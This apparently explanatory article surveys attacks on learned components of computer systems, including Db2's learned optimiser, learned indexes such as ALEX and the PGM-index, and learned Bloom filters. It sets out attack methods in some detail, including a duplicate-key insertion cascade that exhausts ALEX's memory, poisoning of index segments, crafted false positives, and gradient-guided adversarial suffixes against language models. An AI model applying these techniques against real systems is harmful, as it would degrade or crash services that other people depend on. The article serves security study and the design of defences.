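# Adversarial inference-time attacks on learned components of computer systems

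## How a query can mislead a learned part of a computer system

Many computer systems contain small trained models, called learned components, whose predictions guide the system's internal decisions and are never shown to users. A database may use one to predict where a record is stored, and a service that offers several language models may use one to predict which of them should answer a question. Engineers add learned components because good predictions save time or memory. In an adversarial inference-time attack on a learned component, an attacker tries to make its predictions wrong, or to steer them, by sending requests that the system accepts as ordinary. The attacker does not alter the model and usually cannot send it input directly.

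### One query, from text to running time

Db2, IBM's database system, has a learned component in its query optimiser, the part that decides how to carry out a query. A query specifies which rows the user wants but not how to find them. The database can read the whole table (a table scan), or it can use an index, a sorted directory of the values in a column, to fetch only the rows it needs. If a query joins several tables, the database can also join them in different orders. All of these plans return the same rows, but some can take far longer than others. Which plan is fastest depends mainly on how many rows satisfy the query's conditions, and the optimiser has to estimate that number before the query runs.

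Finnie, an engineer at IBM, explains in *The Neural Networks Powering the Db2 AI Query Optimizer* that the estimate comes from a neural network, with a separate network for each table. He gives the example of a query for rows where column C1 is at least 42, column C4 is between "a" and "b", and the text in column C8 matches a certain pattern. The text of the query is the system input, meaning what the user sends, and the model never receives it. The optimiser first rewrites the conditions on C1 and C4 as ranges. C1 runs from 42 to 500, the largest value in that column, and C4 runs from "a" to "b". The model also covers columns C2, C3 and C5, which the query doesn't mention, so the optimiser uses their full ranges. It then converts both ends of every range into numbers on a common scale. The simplest such scaling subtracts the column's minimum and divides by its spread, so 42 in a column that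 runs from 0 to 500 becomes 0.084. (Db2's own encoding is somewhat more complex.) The resulting ten numbers, two for each of the five columns, are the model input, meaning the features that the system derives from the system input and gives to the model.

The condition on C8 does not reach the model, because the model does not cover that column. The optimiser estimates that condition's effect with older statistical formulas and multiplies the result by the model's estimate. Zuzarte and Corvinelli point out in *The AI Query Optimizer Features in Db2 Version 12.1* that this amounts to assuming the conditions are independent of each other.

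The network is tiny, with between about 1,600 and 9,600 parameters. It predicts selectivity, the share of the table's rows that satisfy the query's conditions, as a number between 0 and 1. In Finnie's toy sample of seven rows, two satisfy the conditions on C1 and C4, so the correct selectivity is 2/7, or about 0.29. For a table of a million rows with the same proportions, the optimiser would estimate about 286,000 matching rows. The optimiser bases its internal decision on this estimate. If the conditions cut several million rows down to a few, an index scan is probably better than a table scan. If the estimate is badly off, the optimiser may choose the wrong scan.

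The visible effect is a delay, which can be large. *Significant Performance Improvements with AI Join Cardinality Estimates in Db2 version 12.1.3* (Strain, Tran and Ostan, 2025) reports a custom query on a three-terabyte test database that took 5.12 seconds with the plan based on learned estimates and 623.11 seconds with the plan based on traditional ones. IBM published this result to promote its model, and no attacker was involved, but it shows how much running time can depend on an estimate. For one large join in the query, which produced about 52 billion rows, the traditional estimate was 0.2 per cent of the true figure and the learned one 1.9 per cent. Although the learned estimate was too low by a factor of about fifty, it still made the optimiser swap the two sides of another join, and that swap alone cut the running time by 98 per cent. The size of an error therefore matters less than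 whether it moves the estimate past a point where the optimiser chooses a different plan. An attacker who wants a slow plan gains nothing from even a huge error that does not cross such a point.

Most users would not know that any of this had happened. According to IBM (2024), the database creates and uses the models automatically once the feature is on.

### Costs and answers

In Db2, a bad prediction cannot change which rows a query returns, because every plan yields the same result, but it can make the query use more time and memory. On a shared server, the extra load also slows other people's queries, because they compete for the same processors.

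In other systems, the prediction can change the answer the system gives. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. It never misses a member, but it sometimes reports a non-member as a member, which is called a false positive. A learned Bloom filter adds a trained model to save memory. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2025) studies an adversary who tries to raise the false positive rate. Each false positive the adversary causes is a wrong answer from the filter. A router that sends a hard question to a weak language model also affects the answer, because the user receives the weak model's response.

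The distinction between the two kinds of system is not exact. A database that runs out of memory gives no answer, and a delay can reveal information to someone who measures it.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

An inference-time attack sends crafted inputs to a trained model without changing its parameters. Poisoning changes what a model learns by influencing its training data. Data leakage occurs when a model's behaviour reveals information about its training data or other people's inputs. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) mentions all three and objects that research on them is often "model-centric", in that it may count a model as vulnerable as soon as an adversarial input changes its classification. The objection is fair for learned components, because a wrong selectivity estimate does no harm if the query plan stays the same.

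The attacks available to a user depend on what the system lets that user do. In Db2, for example, the database trains the network for a table by drawing a random sample of the rows, generating about a million artificial queries from the sampled values, and labeling each query with the share of sampled rows that match. It doesn't train on users' own queries, so a user who can only read the table can try an inference-time attack but cannot poison the model. Permission to insert rows makes poisoning possible, because new rows can shift the sample and Db2 retrains when the data have changed enough. Leakage is in principle a concern with both kinds of user, because the network summarizes the table, including rows that a user may have no right to see.

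These threats also reinforce one another. An attacker who has learned from leakage how the data are distributed can more easily craft a misleading query. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, complain that existing studies largely treat the threats in isolation. Doing so would be a mistake for learned components.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's parameters, and a black-box attack does not. Db2 stores its networks in binary form in a catalog table, so an attacker who could read that table and decode the contents would have white-box access. Other attackers have to send queries and observe how the system responds. An ordinary user may have only the running time to learn from, but a user with access to Db2's "explain" facility can read the model's predictions directly, because it prints the plan for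 a query together with the selectivity that the model predicted for its conditions.

An attacker who lacks white-box access can train a substitute model, craft an input against it with full knowledge of its parameters, and send that input to the real system. The attack relies on transfer, which is when an input optimised against one model also succeeds against another. For a component like Db2's, computing power would not be an obstacle, because the database trains each network in about a minute on a single processor. The main difficulty would be obtaining data that resemble the victim's table.

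### Adversarial examples

Most research on inference-time attacks concerns user-facing models, especially image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input crafted, often by a small change, to make a trained model err. *SHERLOC* (2026), a study of what defenders can infer about attackers from their attacks, cites Szegedy and colleagues (2014) for the basic finding. In the standard illustration, changes too slight for a person to notice cause a classifier to mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly.

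The usual formula starts from the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Let f be the model, x an input, y the correct output, and L(f(x), y) the loss, which is large when the prediction is bad. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce L. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase it:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

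Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size under a chosen measure, and ε is the largest size allowed. For images, the measure is often the largest change to any pixel. An attacker who wants one particular wrong output t minimises L(f(x + δ), t) under the same bound.

With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient, a list of numbers g₁, g₂, … that give the rate at which the loss rises as each input number rises. If the attacker changes the input numbers by small amounts δ₁, δ₂, …, the loss grows by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when every input number changes by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, and it then equals ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …). A photograph may have hundreds of thousands of input numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect on the loss. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times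 and recompute the gradient after each one.

Only part of this applies to Db2. Its networks cover at most 20 columns and so have at most 40 inputs, which leaves few small changes whose effects can add up. But the attacker doesn't have to stay close to a normal query, because nobody compares a strange query with the normal one it might have been. The attacker is therefore limited by which queries the system accepts, not by the bound ε.

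Text needs a different method because a model processes it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can only replace a token with another, not change it by a small ε. In gradient-guided search, the attacker appends a short run of arbitrary tokens to a prompt and chooses the prediction that the model should make. The gradient at each position gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss for that prediction. Because the gradient is only reliable for small steps and replacing a token is a jump, the attacker uses these estimates only to draw up a shortlist. The attacker then runs the model on a random selection from the shortlist, keeps the replacement that gives the lowest loss, and repeats the process, often for hundreds of rounds. The result is an adversarial suffix, a short token sequence that shifts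 the model's prediction and often looks like gibberish to a human reader. The best-known version of the search, greedy coordinate gradient, dates from 2023. It requires the gradients of some model, so against a system whose parameters are secret it relies on transfer from another model. Several attacks in later sections use this search or a close variant.

### Older attacks of the same shape

Attackers were exploiting the gap between typical and worst-case behaviour long before systems contained trained models. In an algorithmic complexity attack, an attacker sends a program a modest amount of input that forces it into its slowest behaviour. The classic treatment is *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003).

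Their main target was the hash table, one of the most common data structures. To store an item under a key, the program computes a hash, a number derived from the key, which assigns the item to one of b buckets. Items in the same bucket form a list, which the program checks for duplicates before adding a new item. If the keys spread evenly, the lists stay short and storing n items takes time proportional to n. If all the keys land in one bucket, the program compares each new item with every earlier one, making 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which grows with the square of n. For keys drawn at random, the probability of this is (1/b)ⁿ⁻¹, so small that programmers could reasonably ignore it, but an attacker can choose the keys deliberately.

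According to Crosby and Wallach, the attack requires that the hash function be deterministic and known to the attacker, that the attacker can supply or predict its input, and that enough hostile input gets through to cause a noticeable slowdown. The programming language Perl met all these conditions. In half an hour on a 450 MHz processor, they found 46 short strings that leave the internal state of Perl's hash function unchanged, so any string built from them has the same hash. Combining three at a time gave 46³, or about 97,000, colliding keys, enough to cause some 4.7 billion comparisons. Perl took almost two hours to load these keys, compared with about 2 seconds for a control set of the same kind of keys, made for a different version of Perl, which do not collide.

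The attack's effect on other programs varied. Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intrusions, was dropping as much as 71 per cent of its traffic after six minutes of an attack that used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides. The web cache Squid only slowed down, taking 14.57 minutes instead of 10.55 to handle about 143,000 requests. Programs that cap the size of their tables may be unaffected, because the tables never get large enough for the quadratic growth to matter.

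Universal hashing is a known defence against hash-collision attacks. The program picks its hash function at random from a suitable family, so the attacker can no longer work out which keys collide. Crosby and Wallach report that it performs comparably to common hash functions, and its security is proved. Learned components often lack such a worst-case guarantee, which is a proved limit on resource use or error that holds for every input, including hostile ones. The usual evidence for a trained model is its average performance on a set of test inputs.

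Unlike a hash function, caches and branch predictors change with use, and in that respect they are closer to a model that learns from its users. A processor's cache keeps recently used data so that a second request for it is faster. When two programs share a cache, one can time its own requests to infer which data the other has been using. A branch predictor uses the way earlier branches went to guess which path a program will take next, and the processor starts work on that path in advance. In the Spectre attacks, which became public in 2018, the attacker's code trains the predictor so that the processor starts down a wrong path in the victim's program. That work leaves traces in the cache, which the attacker can detect by timing requests. These attacks work because caches and branch predictors make predictions from the past activity of the programs that share them, even though neither contains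 a neural network.

### What the model adds to the risk

Given this history, a successful attack on a system with a learned component proves little about the component, because the system might have been just as easy to attack without it. *Learned-Database Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for distinguishing vulnerabilities that come from the learned component from those the system would have anyway. The paper compares learned components to caches, since users who do not trust one another often share them, and gives two reasons why the risks are hard to see. The first is that attackers cannot interact with the model directly, just as the author of a Db2 query never handles the ten numbers that reach the network. The second is that the learned and conventional versions of a system often differ only subtly in what they expose to attack.

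The analyst first traces the information flows between the attacker and the model. An information flow is a dependence of one quantity on another, so that changing one affects the other or observing one reveals the other. The relevant flows run from things that an attacker controls into the model, and from the model to things that an attacker can observe, such as the running time. The analyst then checks whether the preconditions for each kind of attack hold. For adversarial inputs, the framework gives two: an information flow from the attacker's input to the output, or a non-robust model, meaning one that is accurate on typical inputs but can be made to err badly on chosen ones. (The comparison of cases near the end considers whether an attack in practice needs both.) Finally, the analyst compares the system with its non-learned baseline, the same system with a conventional method in place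 of the model. Only a weakness that the baseline lacks counts as a risk that the model has added.

Db2 is an example of how much work the last two steps involve. The information flow is clear because whoever writes the query sets the ranges that go into the network. Robustness is harder to judge. Zuzarte and Corvinelli tested the model on more than 32,000 generated queries and found that most estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is evidence about typical queries, but a random test can easily miss the exceptions an attacker looks for. The old formulas did worse on the same test. Their errors varied widely, and they strongly tended to estimate too low. The model would add a risk only if an attacker could find queries on which it does more harm than the old formulas, and average results cannot show whether such queries exist.

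In a 2022 preprint, Schuster and colleagues surveyed nine classes of learned system and marked adversarial inputs as an added risk for five of them. Query optimisers and job schedulers are not among the five, for reasons explained in the discussion of query optimisers. The count applies only to the preprint, which dealt with learned systems in general. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 covers only components that database researchers are exploring.

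The five marks also come from analysis, which is weaker evidence than a working attack. Schuster and colleagues built three attacks. The first recovered past queries from a database, the second made an index's memory use grow exponentially until it crashed within seconds, and the third let users of a shared index learn about each other's keys by timing queries on their own keys. By the definitions above, the first and third are leakage and the second is poisoning. None of them makes a fixed model err on a crafted input, so the evidence for inference-time attacks has to come from work on the individual components.

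## Learned indexes that find records by prediction

A database index takes a key, such as a customer number, and finds where the matching record is stored. The usual structure is the B-tree, a tree of small sorted nodes. A lookup starts at the root, compares the key with the keys in the node, follows a pointer to the child that covers the right range, and repeats until it reaches the record. The work grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, regardless of their values.

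Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, pointed out that a model can do the same job. Suppose the records lie in an array in order of their keys. Let F(x) be the share of keys that are no larger than x, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution function. In an array of N records, the position of a key is then

position = F(key) × N

If 30 per cent of a million keys are no larger than 4,200, the record with key 4,200 is at about position 300,000. Any model that approximates F, the fraction of keys no larger than a given key, can therefore serve as an index. Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020) note in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* that a B-tree holding only every nth key is also an approximate index, with an error of at most n − 1 positions.

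A model is attractive because it is small. Evenly spread keys lie close to a straight line when plotted against their positions, and two numbers describe that line however many keys there are. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, measured several indexes on 200 million keys from YCSB, a benchmark whose keys imitate user IDs. A B+-tree, the type of B-tree common in databases, took about 14 MB, while the PGM-index, a learned index described below, took about 0.01 MB.

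Most real keys don't lie along one line, so Kraska and colleagues proposed the recursive model index, which arranges models in stages. In a two-stage index, the root model's coarse prediction selects one of many second-stage models, and that model predicts the position. With 1,000 second-stage models, a root prediction of 0.30 selects model 300, which only has to fit the keys the root sends to it.

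The prediction is usually off by some distance, so the index searches nearby positions for the record. If the largest error is 16 per cent of the array, to use Marcus and colleagues' example, the index searches from 16 per cent below the predicted position to 16 per cent above it. Because this search finds the right record even when the model is badly wrong, an attacker can change how much searching a lookup takes but can't make the index return a false answer.

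### What a bad prediction costs

An attacker who can only look up keys does best by requesting one whose position the model predicts badly. Binary search halves the remaining range at every step. Searching 10 positions either side of the prediction takes about 5 steps and searching 100,000 either side takes about 18, so an error ten thousand times larger requires less than four times as many steps. Even a binary search of all 200 million keys takes only 28 steps. Step counts understate the difference a little, because distant probes miss the processor's cache more often than nearby ones, but a lookup still takes roughly a microsecond.

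An attacker who can add keys before the database builds the index has more control over the model's error. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) presented the first such attack. Each added key moves every larger key up by one position, which distorts the line the model has to fit. The method tries the free values next to existing keys, adds the one that raises the model's squared error most, and repeats. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) proved that this choice is optimal for a single key. Repeating it for several keys isn't always optimal, but in 3,000 test cases it reached at least 93 per cent of the largest possible error.

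*Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (Jue, 2026) reports a resulting increase of up to 24 to 70 times in a recursive model index's prediction error. Even a search range 70 times larger adds only about six steps to a binary search. The data can affect lookup time more than the attack does. In the YCSB tests above, a recursive model index took 0.54 microseconds per lookup, and on the same number of Facebook keys, with no attacker, it took 1.35. The poisoned keys that Sato and colleagues designed against the PGM-index slowed the recursive model index by at most a third.

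### How a few hundred insertions exhaust the memory

The original recursive model index is read-only. ALEX, a learned index from 2020, accepts new keys while it runs, and an attacker can exploit its procedure for making room for them.

ALEX is a tree. The data nodes at the bottom each cover a range of key values and hold their records in an array with deliberate gaps. The internal nodes above them each have an array of pointers to their children. Every node also has a linear model, which predicts the pointer to follow in an internal node and the slot where a record belongs in a data node. ALEX puts a new record in the predicted slot and, if that slot is full, shifts records towards the nearest gap. It counts these shifts and the extra search steps that wrong predictions cause. When a data node's count gets far too high, ALEX treats this as a catastrophe and splits the node in two.

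Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, found that inserting a single key repeatedly can make this splitting continue uncontrollably. In their example, the key is 13 and belongs to a data node covering the values from 10 to 20.

1. The attacker inserts about 200 copies of the key. The model predicts the same slot for all of them, so they pile up in a solid block, and each new copy forces ALEX to shift the older ones.
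2. One more copy takes the cost over the threshold. ALEX splits the node at 15, the middle of its range. All 201 copies land in the new node for 10 to 15, and the other node gets none of them.
3. The parent had one pointer to the old node and now needs two. It has no spare pointer, so ALEX doubles the parent's whole pointer array, including the pointers to children that have nothing to do with the split.
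4. ALEX re-inserts the 201 copies into their new node one at a time, which rebuilds the block and its cost. The new node splits at 12.5, the pointer array doubles again, and the copies move together into the range from 12.5 to 15, then 12.5 to 13.75, and so on.
5. When the pointer array reaches its limit of 16 MB, ALEX creates a new internal node lower down, and the doubling starts again there.

With eight-byte pointers, an array of two pointers reaches 16 MB after only 20 doublings. One insertion triggers the whole cascade, which continues until the machine runs out of memory. On a server with 256 GB of memory, Yang and colleagues saw ALEX use up 0.84 GB per second after 472 insertions.

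Schuster and colleagues had crashed an index within seconds by attacking the same splitting rule with distinct keys packed closely together. Their attacker estimates the key range from a sample of 1,000 keys, picks a random position in it, and inserts 10,000 consecutive keys, spaced 1 apart for whole numbers and 10⁻¹³ apart for decimals. The attacker then repeats this at other positions. A cluster of decimal keys is only 10⁻⁹ wide, so a node that covers one unit of the key range can halve its range almost 30 times before it is as narrow as the cluster.

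That result depends heavily on the data. Yang and colleagues ran both attacks against ALEX instances that started with 10 million keys from one of four datasets. The table gives the number of insertions each attack needed to exhaust 64 GB.

| Keys already in the index | Repeated key (Yang and colleagues) | Clusters of close keys (Schuster and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudes of places | 423 | 63 million |
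| Longitude and latitude combined | 428 | 2,069 |
| YCSB user IDs | 662 | 1,024 |
| Lognormal (synthetic) | 526 | no crash after 200 million |

Yang and colleagues report that the clusters only work when they land in the leftmost data node of a subtree, and an attacker who doesn't know the tree can only hit one by luck. No split can separate copies of one key, so they work in any data node, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the stored keys. This version of the attack requires a database that accepts duplicate keys. Many databases need duplicate keys, and refusing them would stop this version but not the one that uses clusters.

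A B-tree isn't vulnerable to this memory attack, so the risk is one that learning has added. When a B-tree node fills up, it divides its keys into two equal groups, and each new node starts half full. ALEX divides the range of values instead because its internal nodes use a linear model to find the right child, which works best when the children cover ranges of regular width. Yang and colleagues note that dividing by the number of keys would require more complicated models in the internal nodes.

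### Whether an insertion is inference or training

The attacker only sends ordinary requests, but Schuster and colleagues class their attack as poisoning because the keys stored in ALEX are its training data. A new key is first an input to a model that predicts where to put it. It then becomes a training example when ALEX rebuilds the data node and fits a new line to the keys. One request serves both purposes within a fraction of a second. Yang and colleagues call their own attacks algorithmic complexity attacks, after the hash-table attacks of Crosby and Wallach, and that name fits equally well.

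It arguably fits better. Poisoning usually works by teaching a model something false, but retraining makes little difference here because no line can assign 201 different slots to 201 identical keys. The damage comes from how ALEX responds to the error. For systems that learn from their users' requests, it is useful to ask which requests change the stored state. In an index, only writes do, so a user with read-only access can't start the cascade.

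Yang and colleagues also tried enlarging an overloaded node instead of splitting it. This stops the memory attack but allows another that slows the index down. Enlarging a node means copying its records and retraining its model, and the retrained line still doesn't fit the keys. The attacker therefore inserts batches of consecutive keys into the middle of the longest packed run in the largest node, so that ALEX keeps enlarging that node. Under a workload of half insertions and half lookups, throughput fell by a factor of 31 to 1,641 when the attacker knew the index or at least the distribution of its keys.

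The slowdown factor of 1,641 in the paper's abstract is for a repaired version of ALEX that Yang and colleagues built for the test. The ordinary version slowed by a factor of 2 to 12 on the datasets where they could measure it. On YCSB and the lognormal keys, it ran out of memory before they could measure the slowdown.

A third attack wastes memory without causing a crash. ALEX enlarges a data node once it is 80 per cent full and leaves the new array 60 per cent full, so a few well-placed keys can create a lot of empty space. Choosing which nodes to enlarge is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a node's weight is the number of keys it still needs and its value is the empty space it will yield. With full knowledge of the index, the attacker raised memory use by 13 to 33 per cent. This increase is modest, given that the attacker had to supply 30 per cent of all the keys to reach the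 upper figure.

Jue found that keys an attacker added before ALEX was built slowed lookups by at most 3 per cent, which is within the noise, whereas keys added in batches at run time slowed them by up to 2.8 times. An attacker who could see the internal nodes did no more damage than one who couldn't. The slowdown again varied by dataset and was smallest for the Facebook keys, because the inserted keys fell among a narrow band of the existing ones.

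These run-time figures need some caution. Jue's attacker without inside knowledge draws keys at random from the whole key range and ignores how the index responds, so the attack is hard to distinguish from heavy legitimate insertion. Jue also ran the B-tree only in the experiments with keys added beforehand, so the factor of 2.8 has no non-learned baseline, and some of it may come from the ordinary growth of the index.

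### The PGM-index: bounded cost, visible timing

Unlike ALEX, the PGM-index, also from 2020, guarantees that its prediction errors stay within a limit ε fixed in advance. Starting from the smallest key, it extends a straight segment over as many keys as it can while every predicted position stays within ε of the true one, and then begins a new segment. It builds a second, smaller index of the same kind over the segments, and repeats this until one segment is left. A lookup searches at most about 2ε positions at each level, which takes eight or nine binary search steps when ε = 128.

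The index also needs at most n/(2ε) segments for n keys, or about 781,000 for 200 million keys and ε = 128. Any 2ε neighbouring keys fit on one segment, because a flat line through the middle of their positions is never wrong by more than ε. The index puts new keys in a separate buffer and later merges them with the rest, so an insertion can't set off a cascade of splits like the one in ALEX.

Sato and colleagues studied how far an attacker can push the index towards that ceiling. The attacker knows all the legitimate keys and ε, and adds keys before the database builds the index. The attacker puts a run of consecutive values next to a legitimate key. A run of 2ε + 1 values raises the position by 2ε + 1 over a very small range of key values. If the legitimate keys are far apart, no segment can rise that steeply and still pass near the next one, so the segment covers only one legitimate key.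 Such runs quickly use up the budget of added keys, so the attacker works through the keys from left to right and decides at each segment how many keys are worth adding.

Adding 10 per cent more keys increased the YCSB index from 663 segments to 79,800 and its size by a factor of 120. On the other real datasets, the index grew by factors of 1.46 to 6.73. Lookups slowed by at most 22 per cent. The B+-tree grew by 10 per cent, and its lookup time changed by at most 2 per cent.

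Even after growing 120 times, the attacked index takes only 1.2 MB, compared with 15.6 MB for the B+-tree. But it loses almost all of its speed advantage, because lookups slow from about 0.65 to 0.79 microseconds and the B+-tree takes 0.80. Sato and colleagues argue that a worst-case guarantee is therefore not the same as robustness, since people choose the PGM-index because it normally does much better than its guarantee, and the attack removes that margin. The argument is sound, but it assumes a strong attacker, who must finish preparing the keys before the index is built. This preparation took between 1 and 15 hours per dataset.

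The guarantee doesn't protect against a user who only wants information. The timing attack by Schuster and colleagues, which let users of a shared index learn about each other's keys, was on a PGM-index. The index fits its segments to everybody's keys at once, so the time one user's lookup takes depends partly on what the others have stored. Limiting the slowdown makes these differences small but doesn't remove them, and an attacker can repeat a lookup many times to average out the noise.

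Lookups in a B-tree reveal much less of this kind of information, because the number of levels depends on how many keys there are and hardly on their values. Measurements by Sato and colleagues support this, though they were made for another purpose. The same added keys that changed the PGM-index's lookup time by up to 22 per cent barely changed the B+-tree's. Someone who times insertions into a B-tree might still notice when a full node splits. Lookups could do little damage to a recursive model index, but they are enough for a leak, so users who cannot insert keys can exploit it too. This matters beyond prototypes, because the search engine Manticore Search uses the PGM-index for its secondary indexes and the database Infinity uses structures based on it.

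### Designs that hold up under updates

Sato and colleagues explain that filtering out harmful keys is difficult because the most harmful ones sit directly beside legitimate keys, where methods that discard outliers won't find them. Adding the harmful keys in advance, so that the attacker has nothing left to gain, would only cause the attack's harm to everyone from the start.

The alternative is an index whose limits hold while the data change. *Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees* (2025) represents each key and its position as a point on a graph, then makes one copy of the points shifted up by ε and another shifted down by ε. A single segment can cover the keys if some straight line passes between the two copies. The index checks this by testing whether the copies' convex hulls, the tightest outlines without dents, intersect, and it can update the hulls as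 keys are added and removed. In a test with many deletions followed by a batch of lookups, the new index was considerably more efficient than its competitors on every dataset, though its designers concede that the scenario may not be realistic.

Deletions are only one of many hostile patterns, and ALEX has no comparable guarantee. The September 2026 survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* still lists adversarial sequences of updates as an open question for learned indexes, along with the full overhead of retraining and moving data in memory. The attacks on ALEX force the index to do both of these kinds of work.

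## Learned Bloom filters that test set membership

A learned Bloom filter tests whether an item is in a set. It accepts some predictions without checking them, so an attacker can make it return a wrong answer. In a learned index, a bad prediction slows the search but never changes the answer, because the index searches around its prediction. Systems often use Bloom filters to avoid a slow search for something that isn't there. A browser can also use one to check whether a web address (URL) is on a list of malicious ones.

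### From hash functions to a classifier

A classical Bloom filter is an array of m bits, all 0 at first, with k hash functions that each map an item to a position in the array. To add an item, the filter sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To test an item, it checks the item's k positions and returns "yes" only if every bit there is 1. The filter never gives a false negative, because adding an item sets all of its bits, but it gives a false positive when other items happen to have set all of a non-member's bits.

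After n items are added to a Bloom filter with m bits and k hash functions, the fraction of bits set to 1 is about ρ = 1 − e^(−kn/m), and the filter wrongly accepts a non-member with probability ρᵏ. With ten bits per item and seven hash functions, ρ is about 0.50 and the false positive rate is about 0.8 per cent. Storing a 50-character URL exactly would take 400 bits instead of ten.

The learned version, which Kraska and colleagues proposed in the same paper as the learned index, puts a classifier in front of a small classical filter, called the backup filter. Engineers train the classifier on the members and a sample of non-members, and it gives each item x a score f(x) between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the learned filter returns "yes". Otherwise it checks the backup filter, which holds only the members that scored below τ. If 80 per cent of the members score at least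 τ, the backup stores only the other 20 per cent. Almashaqbeh and colleagues cite a report by the games company Roblox that learned Bloom filters cut the cost of some of its production database queries by 25 per cent.

A non-member gets a "yes" in one of two ways. Either the model accepts it, or the model rejects it and the backup filter errs. If p is the share of non-member queries that the model accepts and b is the backup's false positive rate, the overall rate is

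p + (1 − p) × b

With p and b both at 0.5 per cent, this gives 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005, or just under 1 per cent.

That figure describes typical queries. An attacker can change p by choosing which items to query, whereas b depends on hash functions. If 90 per cent of the attacker's queries are non-members that score above τ, the false positive rate across all the attacker's queries is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.005, or about 90 per cent. If all of them score above τ, it is 100 per cent. A larger backup filter would not prevent these false positives, because items that score above τ never reach it.

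### A rate that depends on the queries

Mitzenmacher (2018), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures*, drew attention to this dependence soon after the design appeared. In his example, the possible items are the whole numbers below one million. The set contains half of the numbers between 1,000 and 2,000, plus 500 others scattered elsewhere. A sensible model accepts everything between 1,000 and 2,000, including about 500 non-members. If queries are spread evenly over the million numbers, the model wrongly accepts about 0.05 per cent of them. If they are spread over the first 100,000, it wrongly accepts 0.5 per cent, and if they all fall between 1,000 and 2,000, every non-member passes. (Mitzenmacher's own totals for the first two cases, 0.04 and 0.22 per cent with the backup included, seem to count only about 200 non-members in the band.)

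A learned Bloom filter's false positive rate depends on the queries it receives. A classical filter has the same expected rate for any set of non-member queries, provided that whoever picks them doesn't know the hash functions. Even a complete list of the members wouldn't help that person predict which non-members will pass. The same list does help an attacker against a learned filter, because the model gives high scores to items that resemble members.

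Mitzenmacher also proves that if the test set and future queries come from the same distribution, the false-positive rate measured on the test set is very likely to be close to the future rate. This guarantee no longer holds if the query distribution changes, which can happen without an attacker. For example, people who check suspicious URLs against a blocklist will naturally ask about URLs that look like the ones on it.

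Experiments confirm that the false positive rates of learned filters can vary widely on ordinary traffic. *How to Train Your Filter* (Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey, 2026) compared several filters on workloads in which a few items account for most of the queries. On one URL blocklist, the learned filters' false positive rate came close to 50 per cent in the worst run, while on other data it fell almost to zero. When the model wrongly accepts a popular item, every query for that item produces another false positive.

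### Finding items that the model accepts

An attacker needs non-members that score above τ. As with queries to Db2, these don't have to stay close to any particular original. Almashaqbeh and colleagues describe two attacks that Reviriego and colleagues published in 2021 and tested on malicious URL detection. In the black-box attack, the attacker queries the filter until it returns a useful answer, then makes small changes to that item to generate further false positives. In the white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and changes the features it relies on, for instance by turning "https" into "http" in a harmless URL. Sato and colleagues also list poisoning and side-channel attacks on learned Bloom filters.

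Even without seeing the filter's answers directly, the attacker can infer them from response times if the system reads from disk only after a "yes."

Sabale and colleagues included a narrower test with a hostile workload in their comparison. They ran five million random queries, recorded the false positives, and mixed them into the next five million. The learned filters' error rate rose with the share of replayed items. So did the error rate of stacked filters, which have no model and instead use layers of classical filters to store commonly requested non-members. Because the two kinds of filter gave overlapping results, the experiment is evidence against filters that can't correct a mistake, but it provides little evidence about the classifier.

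Only the adaptive filter kept a low false-positive rate. It stores a short fingerprint of each member, and when the system reports a false positive, it lengthens the fingerprint that caused it so that the filter rejects the same item next time. This requires access to the full list of members, which can stay on disk. When a learned filter's model wrongly accepts an item, the only comparable fix is retraining, and in Sabale and colleagues' tests with changing data, retraining sometimes raised the false-positive rate.

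### Conventional structures also fail

Replay is only one way to attack a filter that has no model. Ordinary Bloom filters often use fast, public hash functions, so an attacker can search offline for items that collide. *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (Tirmazi, 2025) studied this attack in LevelDB and RocksDB, two widely used key-value stores. An attacker who can insert keys picks each one so that all k of its positions are still 0. After m/k insertions, the m-bit array is full and the filter returns "yes" for every query. For 4,096 bits and seven hash functions, that takes 585 keys, compared with roughly 4,900 chosen at random. A simple search on one machine took 11 seconds to find enough keys to fill a LevelDB filter of about this size. As the false positive rate rose, lookups of missing keys eventually took twice as long in LevelDB and eight times as long in RocksDB.

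This attack requires write access, but queries alone can cause failures in cardinality sketches, which estimate how many distinct items a data set contains. HyperLogLog, the most widely used cardinality sketch, hashes each item to a random priority, divides the items into k groups, and keeps only the most extreme priority in each group. More distinct items produce more extreme priorities, so these k values are enough to estimate the count.

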